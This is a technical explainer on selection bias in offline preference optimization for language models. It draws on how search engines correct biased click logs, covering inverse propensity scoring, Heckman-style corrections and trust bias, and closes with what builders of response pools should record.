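# Selection bias in offline preference optimization from fixed response pools

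## Preference training from a fixed pool of responses

In preference training, a language model learns from judgements that one answer is better than another. In offline preference optimization, all of these judgements concern answers from a set stored before training began. The possible comparisons therefore depend on which people or models wrote those answers. Selection bias is the systematic error that results when some answers, or some judgements of them, were more likely than others to enter the data. Collecting more data in the same way does not remove this error, because the new data is biased in the same way.

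A prompt is the text a user sends, and a response is the text the model returns. The model generates its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response. A language model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses for every possible prompt. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(y | x) for the probability that policy π gives response y to prompt x. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) base their survey of the field, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, on this view. Much of the theory ignores the tokens and treats the whole response as a single choice from a very large set, a simplification that Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) examine in *From r to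 Q*.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give a typical preference record in the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new date. The other suggests saying you were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. A person, or now often another model, reads both and picks the first, so the first is labeled "chosen" and the second "rejected". A dataset holds many thousands of these records, and their stored responses form the response pool. Lambert (2026) points out in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a chosen response need not be correct. It was only judged better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

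### From comparisons to rewards

Turning verdicts into something a model can maximise takes an assumption about where verdicts come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), a number for how good it is, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

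The logistic function σ turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that the first wins the comparison. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to the reward of every response changes none of these figures, so comparisons can measure only differences in quality, not its absolute level.

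The Bradley–Terry assumption is convenient but often somewhat false. Zeng and colleagues show how it can fail even when every judge is consistent. Suppose three judges rank three answers, best first, as 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3. Two of the three judges prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. No assignment of rewards can produce this cycle, so the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified here, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth exactly.

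### The objective and its optimum

Given rewards, the obvious aim is a policy whose responses score highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for holding the policy back. A learned reward is accurate only near the responses it came from, and an unrestrained policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is normally the model as it stood before preference training:

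maximise: (average of r(x, y) over responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all y of π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The divergence between π and π_ref is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if π can give a response to which π_ref assigns zero probability. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a smaller β lets π move further from its starting point, π_ref, to increase reward.

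This objective has an exact solution. Write Z(x) for the sum, over all responses, of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). A few lines of algebra, which Lambert works through, turn the objective for a given prompt into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆), where

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π⋆. Each probability under π⋆ is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under π⋆, however high its reward. The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, and there are far too many to add up.

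### Direct preference optimization

The older route towards π⋆ is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Engineers first fit a reward model to the comparisons, that is, a model that gives each response a score. Then they have the policy generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the policy, over and over. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the separate reward model and the generation. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for π⋆ and solved it for the reward:

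r(x, y) = β log( π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The troublesome term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains expresses the chance of each verdict through the probabilities of two policies, and training can look for the policy that makes the recorded verdicts most probable. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the loss is

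L(π) = − average over records of log σ( β log( π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − β log( π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) )

Each β log-ratio acts as an implicit reward, which is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference policy and negative if it has made it less likely. At the start π equals π_ref, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every record is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 1 and the policy then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the predicted probability of the verdict rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly on records where the rejected response currently has the higher implicit reward.

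The loss is an average over the records in the pool, so a response outside the pool has no term of its own. Its probability can still change during training, because the same neural network computes the probabilities of all responses and these must sum to one, but the change isn't based on any judgement of that response.

### Where the responses come from

The logging policy, μ, is the model or mixture of models that generated the pool. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used μ to distinguish offline training, which uses only responses that existed before training began, from online (or on-policy) training, which uses responses that the current model generates as it learns. They ran both with the same prompts and the same loss, that of identity preference optimization, a close relative of DPO. The offline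 runs took responses from a fixed dataset, so μ stayed the same, while in the online runs μ changed with every policy update. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) makes the same distinction in a setting with a reward model, between a fixed log from the reference policy and a sampling policy that changes each round.

Online training can still depend heavily on a fixed pool. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, as in ordinary RLHF, the policy generates new responses, but a model trained on the same stored comparisons judges them. Online training does gain direct access to the policy's own behaviour. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data* that the KL divergence in the objective is an average over responses from π itself, so estimating it requires samples from the current policy, which a purely offline method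 never draws.

Writers use these terms differently. Zhao and colleagues use "offline" and "online" to describe whether the dataset is fixed, and "off-policy" and "on-policy" to describe whether the responses came from the current model. Practitioners use "on-policy" more loosely. According to Lambert, they apply it to preference data that comes from the current family of models. The terms are easy to confuse because a pool can be offline and, at first, on-policy. If the starting model generated the pool, the data matches the policy exactly at the first training step and less and less well afterwards.

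The original DPO recipe is to sample two responses to each prompt from the reference policy π_ref, have people label them, and train on the labeled pairs, so the logging policy μ is the same as π_ref. Many theoretical analyses also assume this, but others allow the two to differ, and in practice they often do. Lambert reports that most popular datasets for DPO and similar methods now consist of outputs from various models, judged by a frontier model. UltraFeedback was the first prominent example. The Tülu 3 data also included some responses from the model being trained. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models of 2025, the developers took chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, so the logging policy was a pair of outside models with fixed roles.

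The DPO loss contains π and π_ref but not μ, the distribution that generated the pool, and training runs just as smoothly when the responses came from a source other than π_ref. To reduce this mismatch, Rafailov and colleagues use the model that generated the pool as the reference policy when it is available. Otherwise, they first train a reference policy to imitate the chosen responses. This narrows the gap between π_ref and μ but adds no responses to the pool.

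### Why pools get reused

Teams reuse preference data mostly because few can afford a new set of human labels each time the model changes. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement in 2026 costs around $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while one from an AI judge costs less than one cent. At $1 to $10 each, 100,000 human comparisons cost between $100,000 and $1 million. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers expect to discard much of the early batches. Data also tends to go stale if a team cannot use it in training right away.

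Researchers also reuse labels from AI judges, even though new ones are cheap, because a fixed file keeps experiments simple. They don't have to generate or score responses during training, and two trials on the same file differ only in what the experimenter changed.

A reused pool holds judgements only of responses that some model generated, and further labelling cannot remove this limit. Even a pool that the starting model wrote lacks many possible responses. If the model generates two responses per prompt, a response that it gives 10% of the time will be missing for 81% of such prompts. Theorists use the term coverage for how well the pool represents the responses that a policy of interest would give. Search engines have a similar problem because users cannot click on a result that the engine never displayed. The classic remedy there, inverse propensity scoring, weights each record by the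 inverse of its probability of entering the log, but it cannot correct for results that have no record.

### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and β is 1. The table gives their true rewards, the two policies, and the steps towards the ideal policy π⋆.

| Response | True reward r | Logging policy μ | Reference policy π_ref | π_ref × exp(r) | Ideal policy π⋆ |
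|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.085 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.815 | 0.173 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.478 | 0.314 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.009 | 0.427 |

The fifth column adds up to Z = 4.702, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. The average reward is 1.0 under the reference policy and 2.08 under the ideal policy. The ideal policy has a KL divergence of 0.54, so its objective is about 1.55. A policy that always gives D has a reward of 3 and a KL penalty of log 10, about 2.30, so its objective is 0.70, lower than the untrained reference policy's 1.0.

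The ideal policy produces D about 43% of the time, more often than any other response. The model to be trained already produces D 10% of the time, but the logging policy, which generated the pool, never did, so the pool contains no comparisons between D and any other response. A million more labels on A, B and C would make the estimated differences among those three more precise but would add no comparisons with D.

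Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study the same three components for a finite set of responses: the preferences, the sampling distribution μ and the reference policy. They draw the two responses in each pair independently from μ, as the example does. Unless they state otherwise, they also assume that μ gives every response a nonzero probability, to avoid cases where the data cannot determine the answer. The example deliberately drops that assumption. A real language model seldom gives any response a probability of exactly zero, so the 0 in the table stands for a probability too small to matter in a pool of realistic size. If a response has a probability of one in 10,000, for example, two draws miss it 99.98% of the time.

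## How search engines correct biased clicks

Search engineers were correcting for selection bias several years before DPO appeared. A search engine's ranker puts the documents most relevant to a query at the top. Engineers can train it on grades from paid experts, but these are expensive, and experts do not always want what users want. Clicks are cheap, arrive quickly and come from the users themselves. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, list these advantages and the main drawback, which is that a result's position strongly influences how many clicks it receives. A ranker trained directly on clicks therefore partly learns where the old ranker put things. Counterfactual learning to rank is the study of how to train on logged clicks while correcting for how the old system displayed its results.

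### The position-based click model

A click model describes how a click depends on what the user saw as well as on what was good. Most of the field starts from an assumption that Ai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank*, trace to work on advertisements by Richardson and colleagues. A user clicks a result if, and only if, the user has examined it and finds it relevant. The position-based model adds that the chance of examination depends only on rank:

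P(click on document d at rank k) = e_k · r_d

Here e_k is the chance that a user examines rank k, and r_d is the chance that a user who examines document d finds it relevant to the query. The log contains only clicks, not these probabilities. A missing click could mean that the user never examined the document, or that the user examined it and did not find it relevant.

Suppose the old ranker puts a news article with relevance 0.4 at rank 1 and an encyclopedia page with relevance 0.6 at rank 3. Users always examine rank 1 but examine rank 3 only a quarter of the time. Over 1,000 searches, the article gets about 400 clicks (1,000 × 1 × 0.4) and the page about 150 (1,000 × 0.25 × 0.6). A ranker trained on these counts will put the article first again, and the next log will contain the same error.

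### Inverse propensity scoring

The propensity of a click record in this model is the chance of examination. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) counts each click at rank k as 1/e_k clicks. Let C be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The average of the weighted click is then

E[ C / e_k ] = P(C = 1) / e_k = e_k · r_d / e_k = r_d

so the weighted click is an unbiased estimate of relevance. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Top-k Learning to Rank with Causal Likelihood Decomposition*, give essentially this proof. In the example, each click at rank 3 counts as four, which gives the page 600 weighted clicks against the article's 400 and restores the right order. The same weights work inside a training loss. If the loss is a sum of penalties over relevant documents, then summing over clicked documents instead, with each penalty multiplied by 1/e_k, gives the same total on average.

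The proof holds only if the click model and e_k are correct and e_k is above zero for every relevant document. Moderate errors in e_k can undo the correction. If an engineer believes that users examine rank 3 with probability 0.4 instead of 0.25, the page's estimated relevance is 0.15/0.4 = 0.375, and the article wrongly stays ahead. Very small propensities also produce very large weights and noisy estimates, so engineers usually set a minimum propensity, which reduces the noise but adds some bias. Even so, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2018) reported in a later version of their paper that the method substantially improved results on a working search engine.

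### Estimating the chance of examination

If every document always appears at the same rank, the log is not enough to determine how often users examine that rank. A click rate of 0.15 at rank 3 could result from an examination chance of 0.25 and a relevance of 0.6, or from an examination chance of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.3. Showing the same document at different ranks resolves the ambiguity. If the encyclopedia page has a click rate of 0.60 at rank 1 and 0.15 at rank 3, users must examine rank 3 a quarter as often as rank 1. IPS requires only this ratio, since multiplying every propensity by the same number does not change the order of the documents.

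The most reliable way to observe the same document at different ranks is to swap some results at random, but this gives some users worse results. Intervention harvesting avoids this by searching old logs for documents that already appeared at several ranks, for instance because the company was testing two rankers at once. Other methods don't need such observations and estimate examination and relevance together from the clicks. Regression-EM, for example, alternates between estimating the two, while the dual learning algorithm uses its current estimate of each to correct the other.

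Nearly all of these methods return a single number for each quantity, with no measure of its uncertainty. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) instead estimate a probability distribution over each value. They simulated 100,000 searches with five results each, in which users examined rank k with probability 1/k. The best version of their model produced distributions centred near the true values, while the usual single-number model underestimated the probability of examination at the top three ranks. However, the widths of the distributions are only a rough guide to uncertainty. They explain that the training objective is highest when each distribution shrinks to a single point, so the widths depend partly on when training stops.

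### Results below the cut-off

Search engines usually display only the top k results for a query. Lower results have a propensity of zero, so IPS cannot correct for the resulting error, called item-selection bias. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (Ovaisi, Ahsan et al., 2020) addresses this bias with a method that the economist James Heckman published in 1979. The method is often used to estimate how education affects wages when the data includes wages only for people who have jobs. Displayed documents, like people with jobs, are not a random sample.

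The method starts by predicting display. Ovaisi and colleagues took both displayed and undisplayed documents and fitted a probit model, which gives the chance of display as Φ(θ·z), where z is a list of the document's features, θ a list of learned weights and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. They then computed a quantity called the inverse Mills ratio for each document, with φ as the normal density:

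λ = φ(θ·z) / Φ(θ·z)

The ratio is about 0.2 for a document with a 90% chance of display and about 1.75 for one with a 10% chance. Finally, they fitted a linear model of clicks on the displayed documents, using the features f and this ratio:

click = α·f + σ·λ + noise

The model includes the extra term λ because a document that was displayed even though its recorded features made that unlikely probably has some merit those features miss. Without λ, the model would attribute that merit to the features. Zhao, Xu and colleagues describe the same problem as collider bias: display depends on both features and relevance, so looking only at displayed documents distorts the relation between the two.

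The fitted model can score documents that no user ever saw, but only by extrapolation, assuming linear effects and normally distributed errors. In their experiments, Ovaisi and colleagues also used the same features to predict display and clicks. Because no variable in the model affected display alone, the model relied entirely on the assumption of normal errors to separate the effect of display from that of relevance.

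A Heckman-style ranker was tested on Yahoo data with expert grades and simulated clicks. The tests varied the number of results displayed, from 1 to 30, and how quickly users' attention fell with rank. In the mildest setting, users examined every displayed result. In the others, they examined the fourth result half, a quarter or an eighth of the time. On the smaller of two datasets, the Heckman-style ranker beat one trained with IPS when attention fell slowly or not at all, but lost when users examined the fourth result only an eighth of the time. On the larger dataset it won at every level of attention tested, and combining the two methods' rankings did better still.

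Noise hurt the IPS ranker most. It did worse than a ranker with no correction when 10% of clicks fell on irrelevant documents and users saw no more than about 15 results. A probable reason is that an accidental click at a low rank gets a large weight.

Oosterhuis and de Rijke proposed a different remedy in 2020, the policy-aware correction, which Oosterhuis (2023), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, sets out. It replaces the examination chance at the rank where a document happened to appear with an average over all the ranks where the old ranker might have put it:

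ρ_d = sum over ranks k of π₀(k | d) · e_k

Here π₀(k | d) is the chance that the old ranker puts document d at rank k, and e_k is zero below the cut-off. Suppose the old ranker is partly random, putting the encyclopedia page at rank 3 in 20% of searches and below the cut-off in the rest. The page's propensity is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and its click rate is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. Dividing the click rate by the propensity gives 0.6, the true relevance.

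If the old ranker always puts the page below the cut-off, ρ_d is zero and the method cannot correct for the missing clicks. It needs a randomised logging policy, or several rankers whose results differ enough that every relevant document sometimes appears. Zhao, Xu and colleagues object that this intervention is expensive. Heckman's approach avoids that expense but relies on assumptions about the hidden documents instead of observing them.

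Both methods correct one document at a time. General-purpose IPS would instead weight each whole ranking using its probability. Oosterhuis shows that this is impractical because there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to fill ten places from 100 candidates, and the old ranker would have to give each one some chance of appearing. The click model avoids this problem by treating a ranking as separate documents, each with its own propensity.

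### Trust in the top results

Users also tend to click top results because they trust the search engine, even when those results are not relevant. This trust bias breaks the rule that users click only what they find relevant. Agarwal and colleagues modelled it in 2019 by letting an examined but irrelevant result have some chance of a click. Write ε⁺ for the chance that a user clicks a relevant result after examining it, and ε⁻ for the corresponding chance with an irrelevant one. Both can vary with rank. The click probability becomes

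P(click) = e_k · ( ε⁺ · r_d + ε⁻ · (1 − r_d) ) = α_k · r_d + β_k

with α_k = e_k(ε⁺ − ε⁻) and β_k = e_k · ε⁻. A result with no relevance at all still has click rate β_k, and no positive weight can turn that into zero. Vardasbi and colleagues therefore added a subtraction in 2020. The average of (C − β_k)/α_k is (α_k · r_d + β_k − β_k)/α_k = r_d, so the corrected click is again unbiased.

In the running example, suppose users click every relevant result they examine. At rank 1 they also click 40% of the irrelevant ones, but at rank 3 they click none. The article's click rate rises from 0.40 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, while the page's rate stays at 0.15. Dividing by the examination chances gives 0.64 and 0.60, which wrongly ranks the article above the page. Subtracting 0.4 from the article's rate and dividing by 0.6 recovers its true relevance of 0.4.

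The engineer now has to estimate both α_k and β_k at each rank. Oosterhuis combines the subtraction with the policy-aware propensity, so a single estimator can correct for position bias, trust bias and the cut-off if all of its inputs are right.

### The test on Baidu's search logs

Most support for these corrections comes from simulations, where researchers generate clicks from much the same click model that the correction assumes. Zou and colleagues made a harder test possible by releasing logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The dataset covers more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022, and experts graded 397,572 query-document pairs for evaluation. Zou and colleagues tried four corrections and found that, overall, none did significantly better than training on raw clicks.

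Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, checked this result because the original experiment had visible problems. A random ordering of the graded documents scored higher than every model in that experiment. The examination probabilities came from a software library instead of Baidu's data, and about a fifth of the documents were placeholders with no useful content.

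Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders and used four methods to estimate how likely users were to examine each rank. All four showed that users strongly favoured the top ranks, so there was a bias to correct. The researchers then trained small neural rankers on about 1.8 million sessions, using fixed numerical features of each document, and repeated each run five times. They also trained six language models from scratch on a larger sample. They trained every ranker only on clicks and tested it against expert grades for 6,985 queries.

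The table reports discounted cumulative gain, which sums the grades of the top ten documents and gives more weight to those near the top. The small rankers in the table use features from the researchers' own language model. The two-tower model learns relevance and examination in separate parts of one network.

| Training loss | Correction | Small rankers | Language models from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
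| Each result separately | None | 7.546 | 7.251 |
| Each result separately | Two-tower | 7.639 | 7.456 |
| Each result separately | IPS | 7.436 | 6.296 |
| Whole result list | None | 7.844 | 8.478 |
| Whole result list | IPS | 7.885 | 7.450 |
| Whole result list | Dual learning | 7.890 | 7.802 |

Among the small rankers, dual learning improved on the uncorrected list loss by a statistically significant but tiny 0.046. Switching from a loss that treats results separately to one that treats them as a whole list gained about 0.3 without any correction. IPS made the small rankers significantly worse when the loss treated results separately. The effects were larger in the language models. The two-tower method helped them, but IPS lowered performance by about one point under either loss, and the best model used no correction.

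With the loss that treats results separately, every corrected small ranker predicted held-out clicks better than the uncorrected one, so the corrections had captured some of the effect of position. But better click prediction didn't lead to rankings that experts preferred. BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s, scored 9.544 and beat every ranker trained on clicks, including those that had the BM25 score as an input.

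Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. Experts and users may want different things. Baidu's ranker was already strong, which makes the effects of rank and relevance on clicks hard to separate. The models were also trained only on documents from the top ten, while the graded documents came from the top 1,000 candidates. This last explanation is the cut-off problem again, which reweighting clicks by rank does not fix. The study covers one search engine and tests only corrections for position bias, so it does not refute the mathematics. But it shows that a correction can be unbiased under its own assumptions and fit real clicks better without improving the ranking by the measure that matters.

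A newer method has done better on the same logs without estimating examination. In *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias*, Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026) predict each document's old rank from its features and keep the residual, the part of the rank that the features do not explain. They multiply the residual by each feature and give the products to the new ranker as extra inputs during training, then set these inputs to zero at search time. The method depends on the residuals varying more for some kinds of document than for others, which the researchers confirmed on three benchmark datasets.

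On Baidu's data, the correction by Islam and colleagues raised a neural ranker's score from 0.415 to 0.553, where 1 is a perfect ordering, and a decision-tree ranker's from 0.454 to 0.525. Several older corrections also beat the uncorrected neural ranker, and regression-EM reached 0.532. However, Islam and colleagues used expert relevance grades to choose every method's settings, which someone with only a click log could not do. They also ran a version without such grades, on simulated clicks, and their method still came first in most comparisons.

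### Bounding the bias that remains

None of these corrections comes with a measure of how much bias is left. Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, derive an upper limit on the harm. They compare the average loss under the logged behaviour with the average loss under an ideal version of it. If the loss always lies between 0 and L_max, then

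difference in average loss ≤ 2 · L_max · √(D/2)

where D is the average KL divergence between logged and ideal behaviour in the steps that carry bias, such as examination. With L_max = 1, a divergence of 0.02 limits the difference to 0.2, and halving that limit requires a quarter of the divergence. A divergence of 0.5 or more makes the bound useless, because two losses between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1 anyway.

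If the ideal is that users examine everything, D is infinite whenever real users skip anything, and the bound gives no information about ordinary position bias. The bound is informative if the ideal allows examination to depend on rank but on nothing else. It then gives an upper limit on the harm from other influences on attention, such as the type of document.

Gong and colleagues also penalise estimated leakage of bias during training. On Yahoo's benchmark with both position and trust bias, their method scored 0.740, compared with 0.715 for dual learning. With position bias alone, it scored only slightly higher than the best alternative, 0.756 compared with 0.751.

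### From result lists to response pools

Most parts of a search log have a counterpart in a pool of model responses.

| Search log | Response pool |
|---|---|
| Query | Prompt |
| Document | Response |
| Old ranker | Logging policy μ, with any rule for choosing which responses to compare |
| Cut-off | Number of responses sampled per prompt, with any filter applied before judging |
| Rank | Order in which the judge sees the responses |
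| Chance of examination | Chance that a response enters a comparison |
| Click | Verdict that a response is the better one |
| Trust in top results | A judge's habit unrelated to quality, such as favouring the response shown first |

The analogy is weakest for the click itself. A user may not have seen a document they didn't click, but a rejected response lost an explicit comparison in which the judge normally read both responses. (Clicks and copies in chat products are closer to search clicks.) A low propensity therefore lowers a document's click rate, whereas it reduces the number of verdicts on a pair of responses without making them less accurate. Moving the encyclopedia page from rank 1 to rank 3 cut its click rate from 0.60 to 0.15. In the earlier example with four responses, the logging policy pairs A with B in 36% of comparisons and B with C in only 6%, but the better response wins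 73% of the time in both cases.

Propensities can also be easier to find for language models than for search engines. Search engineers have to infer from users' behaviour how likely they were to look at a result. A language model computes the probability of each response it generates, so anyone who has the logging model and its sampling settings can calculate how likely a particular response was.

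These methods are hard to apply to language models because there are so many possible responses. A search engine has an index of the documents it did not display, so engineers can compute features for them, as the Heckman-style method requires, or occasionally move each one up the list, as the policy-aware method requires. Nobody has an index of the responses that a model did not write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences just ten tokens long, so random sampling could not give each one a useful chance of appearing.

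Search researchers also faced a very large number of possible rankings, and they handled it by splitting each ranking into documents with their own clicks. An ordinary preference label covers the whole response and cannot be split this way, so the correction must use the propensity of the complete response, which is usually tiny.

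## Recording how the pool was made

Each click correction in the last section needed some fact about how the old search engine displayed its results. Correcting a response pool likewise takes facts about how its builders made it, and most of these disappear unless someone writes them down at the time. A comparison has to pass four stages to enter the pool, so its propensity is a product:

P(comparison enters) = P(models generate both responses) × P(builders pair and show them) × P(judge gives a verdict) × P(builders keep the record)

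Each factor is conditional on the comparison having passed the earlier stages, and if any factor is zero, the product is zero. In the example with four responses, the logging policy draws B and C together 6% of the time. If the builders show every pair, users vote on a fifth of them and a filter keeps half the votes, the propensity is 0.06 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.006.

Generation and pairing affect only how many comparisons there are of each kind. But voting and filtering can depend on which response the judge preferred, and when they do, the recorded win rates are wrong as well.

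| Stage | What to record | What builders usually lose | What needs it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Model version, system prompt, sampling settings, probability of each token | Sampling settings, access to the exact model | Density ratios, coverage checks |
| Pairing and display | All candidates, the pairing rule, the order shown | Candidates that no judge saw | IPS for pairs, correction for order |
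| Judgement | Judge, instructions, author of the prompt, pairs with no verdict | Silence, the judge's goal | Models of willingness to respond, adjustment for goals |
| Filtering | Every rule and every discarded record | The discarded records | IPS or a Heckman-style correction |

### Generating the responses

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from 17, answer each one. We can calculate the propensities from this design alone. Each model answered about 24% of the prompts, and both models in any given pair answered 4.4% of them, or about 2,800 prompts.

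The probability of a particular response is harder to recover. Cui and colleagues varied the system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's text, by randomly picking a principle such as honesty or helpfulness. The same model gives a response a different probability under each system prompt, so the record has to include the one used.

The record also has to include the sampling settings. Temperature, the most common setting, raises each token's probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.7 cuts the last one to 0.05. Another setting, top-p, drops the least likely tokens, so many responses have a propensity of exactly zero.

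Small mistakes about these settings compound over a long response. The average response in UltraFeedback has 305 tokens, so overestimating every token's probability by 1% makes the estimate for a response of that length about 21 times its true value. Cui and colleagues give temperatures for the tests of their trained models, but not for generating the pool. Three of the 17 models were commercial (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Bard), and outsiders cannot compute their probabilities. About 58% of the prompts have a response from at least one of these three models.

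Saving the token probabilities during generation avoids all of this, at the cost of one number per token.

### Choosing and showing pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) built several pools that differ mainly in the pairing rule. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families answered every prompt, which gives 435 possible pairs per prompt. The paper compared nine methods for choosing one pair. Five of these methods show the range of propensities.

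| Rule | Pair chosen for each prompt | Propensity of a given pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 1/435 |
| MaxMin | The best and the worst, after a judge scores all 30 | 1 or 0 |
| DeltaQwen | Always Qwen 3 32B (chosen) and Qwen 3 0.6B (rejected) | 1 or 0 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 1 or 0 |
| DRTS | A probable best and a probable worst, with some randomness | Between 0 and 1 |

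After DPO on the same 8-billion-parameter model, the average gain on four benchmarks ranged from 0.016 to 0.137, depending on the rule. DeltaQwen gave the largest gain, but a reward model trained on its pairs improved by 0.100, while one trained on random pairs improved by 0.278.

Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) chooses a pair of responses using a reward model that gives each response a lower and an upper bound on its quality. The program draws a random number between the bounds for every response and picks the response with the highest number, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. If one response has bounds of 1 and 3 and another has bounds of 0 and 2, the second gets the higher draw one time in eight. To correct for this selection later, an analyst can estimate any pair's propensity by repeating the draws many times, but only with the bounds used when the pair was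 chosen. Melikidze and colleagues updated the reward model after every 64 prompts, so the final version gives the wrong bounds for earlier prompts.

Readers can learn little about the resulting mixture from a list of the models involved. One rule, designed to find the most uncertain comparison, mostly selected small, old models because their quality varied so much. Two others, designed to find strong responses, mostly selected large, recent models.

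The order in which a judge sees the responses also matters. Cui and colleagues tested SteamSHP, a public reward model that reads two responses at once, on human judgements of helpfulness. It agreed with the human 72.0% of the time when the preferred response came first and 38.8% when it came second. An analyst can measure and correct for this kind of bias if the builders randomise the order and record it, but cannot separate the effect of order from that of quality if the stronger model's response always comes first. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored all four responses in a single prompt, so the order of all four belongs in the record.

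AI judges can also fail to give a usable verdict. Melikidze and colleagues tried several ways of getting scores from the same judge, Qwen 3 235B. When the judge wrote each score as a whole number, 14.7% of pairs tied, but averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, produced no ties. Prompting the judge to reason before writing a score produced 20,181 unreadable outputs in about 486,000 calls. A builder who drops ties and errors will therefore keep different pairs under each method.

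### When users stay silent

Chat products collect feedback from buttons for copying a response or giving it a thumbs-up. This feedback costs almost nothing, but most users press neither button. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for learning from such logs. They write Y* = 1 if the user likes a response, T = 1 if the user is willing to act on it, and Y = 1 if the log contains a copy. Then

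Y = Y* · T

This is the position-based click model with the user's willingness to act in place of examination. Willingness depends on the conversation rather than on a known rank. For example, users often copy a good factual answer into a document but seldom copy a good reply in casual chat.

Suppose users like 60% of responses in both settings, and are willing to copy 80% of factual answers but only 10% of chat replies. The four possible groups then have these shares:

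| Group | Y* | T | Copy in the log? | Factual answers | Chat replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | Yes | 48% | 6% |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | No | 12% | 54% |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | No | 32% | 4% |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | No | 8% | 36% |

Users liked 23% of the uncopied factual answers (12/52) and 57% of the uncopied chat replies (54/94). A reward model that treats missing feedback as dislike would instead learn that factual answers are eight times as good as chat replies.

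ImplicitRM trains two estimators together. One predicts r, the chance that the user likes a response, and the other predicts t, the chance that the user is willing to act. Both are small networks that take their input from the same frozen language model. At each step the program uses the current estimates to divide every uncopied response among the three silent groups. The chance that the user liked it is

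P(liked | not copied) = r(1 − t) / (1 − r·t)

The preference estimator then trains on these fractions as if they were labels. A copied response counts as fully liked, while an uncopied factual answer counts as 23% liked and 77% disliked. The action estimator trains the same way on the chance that the user was willing to act.

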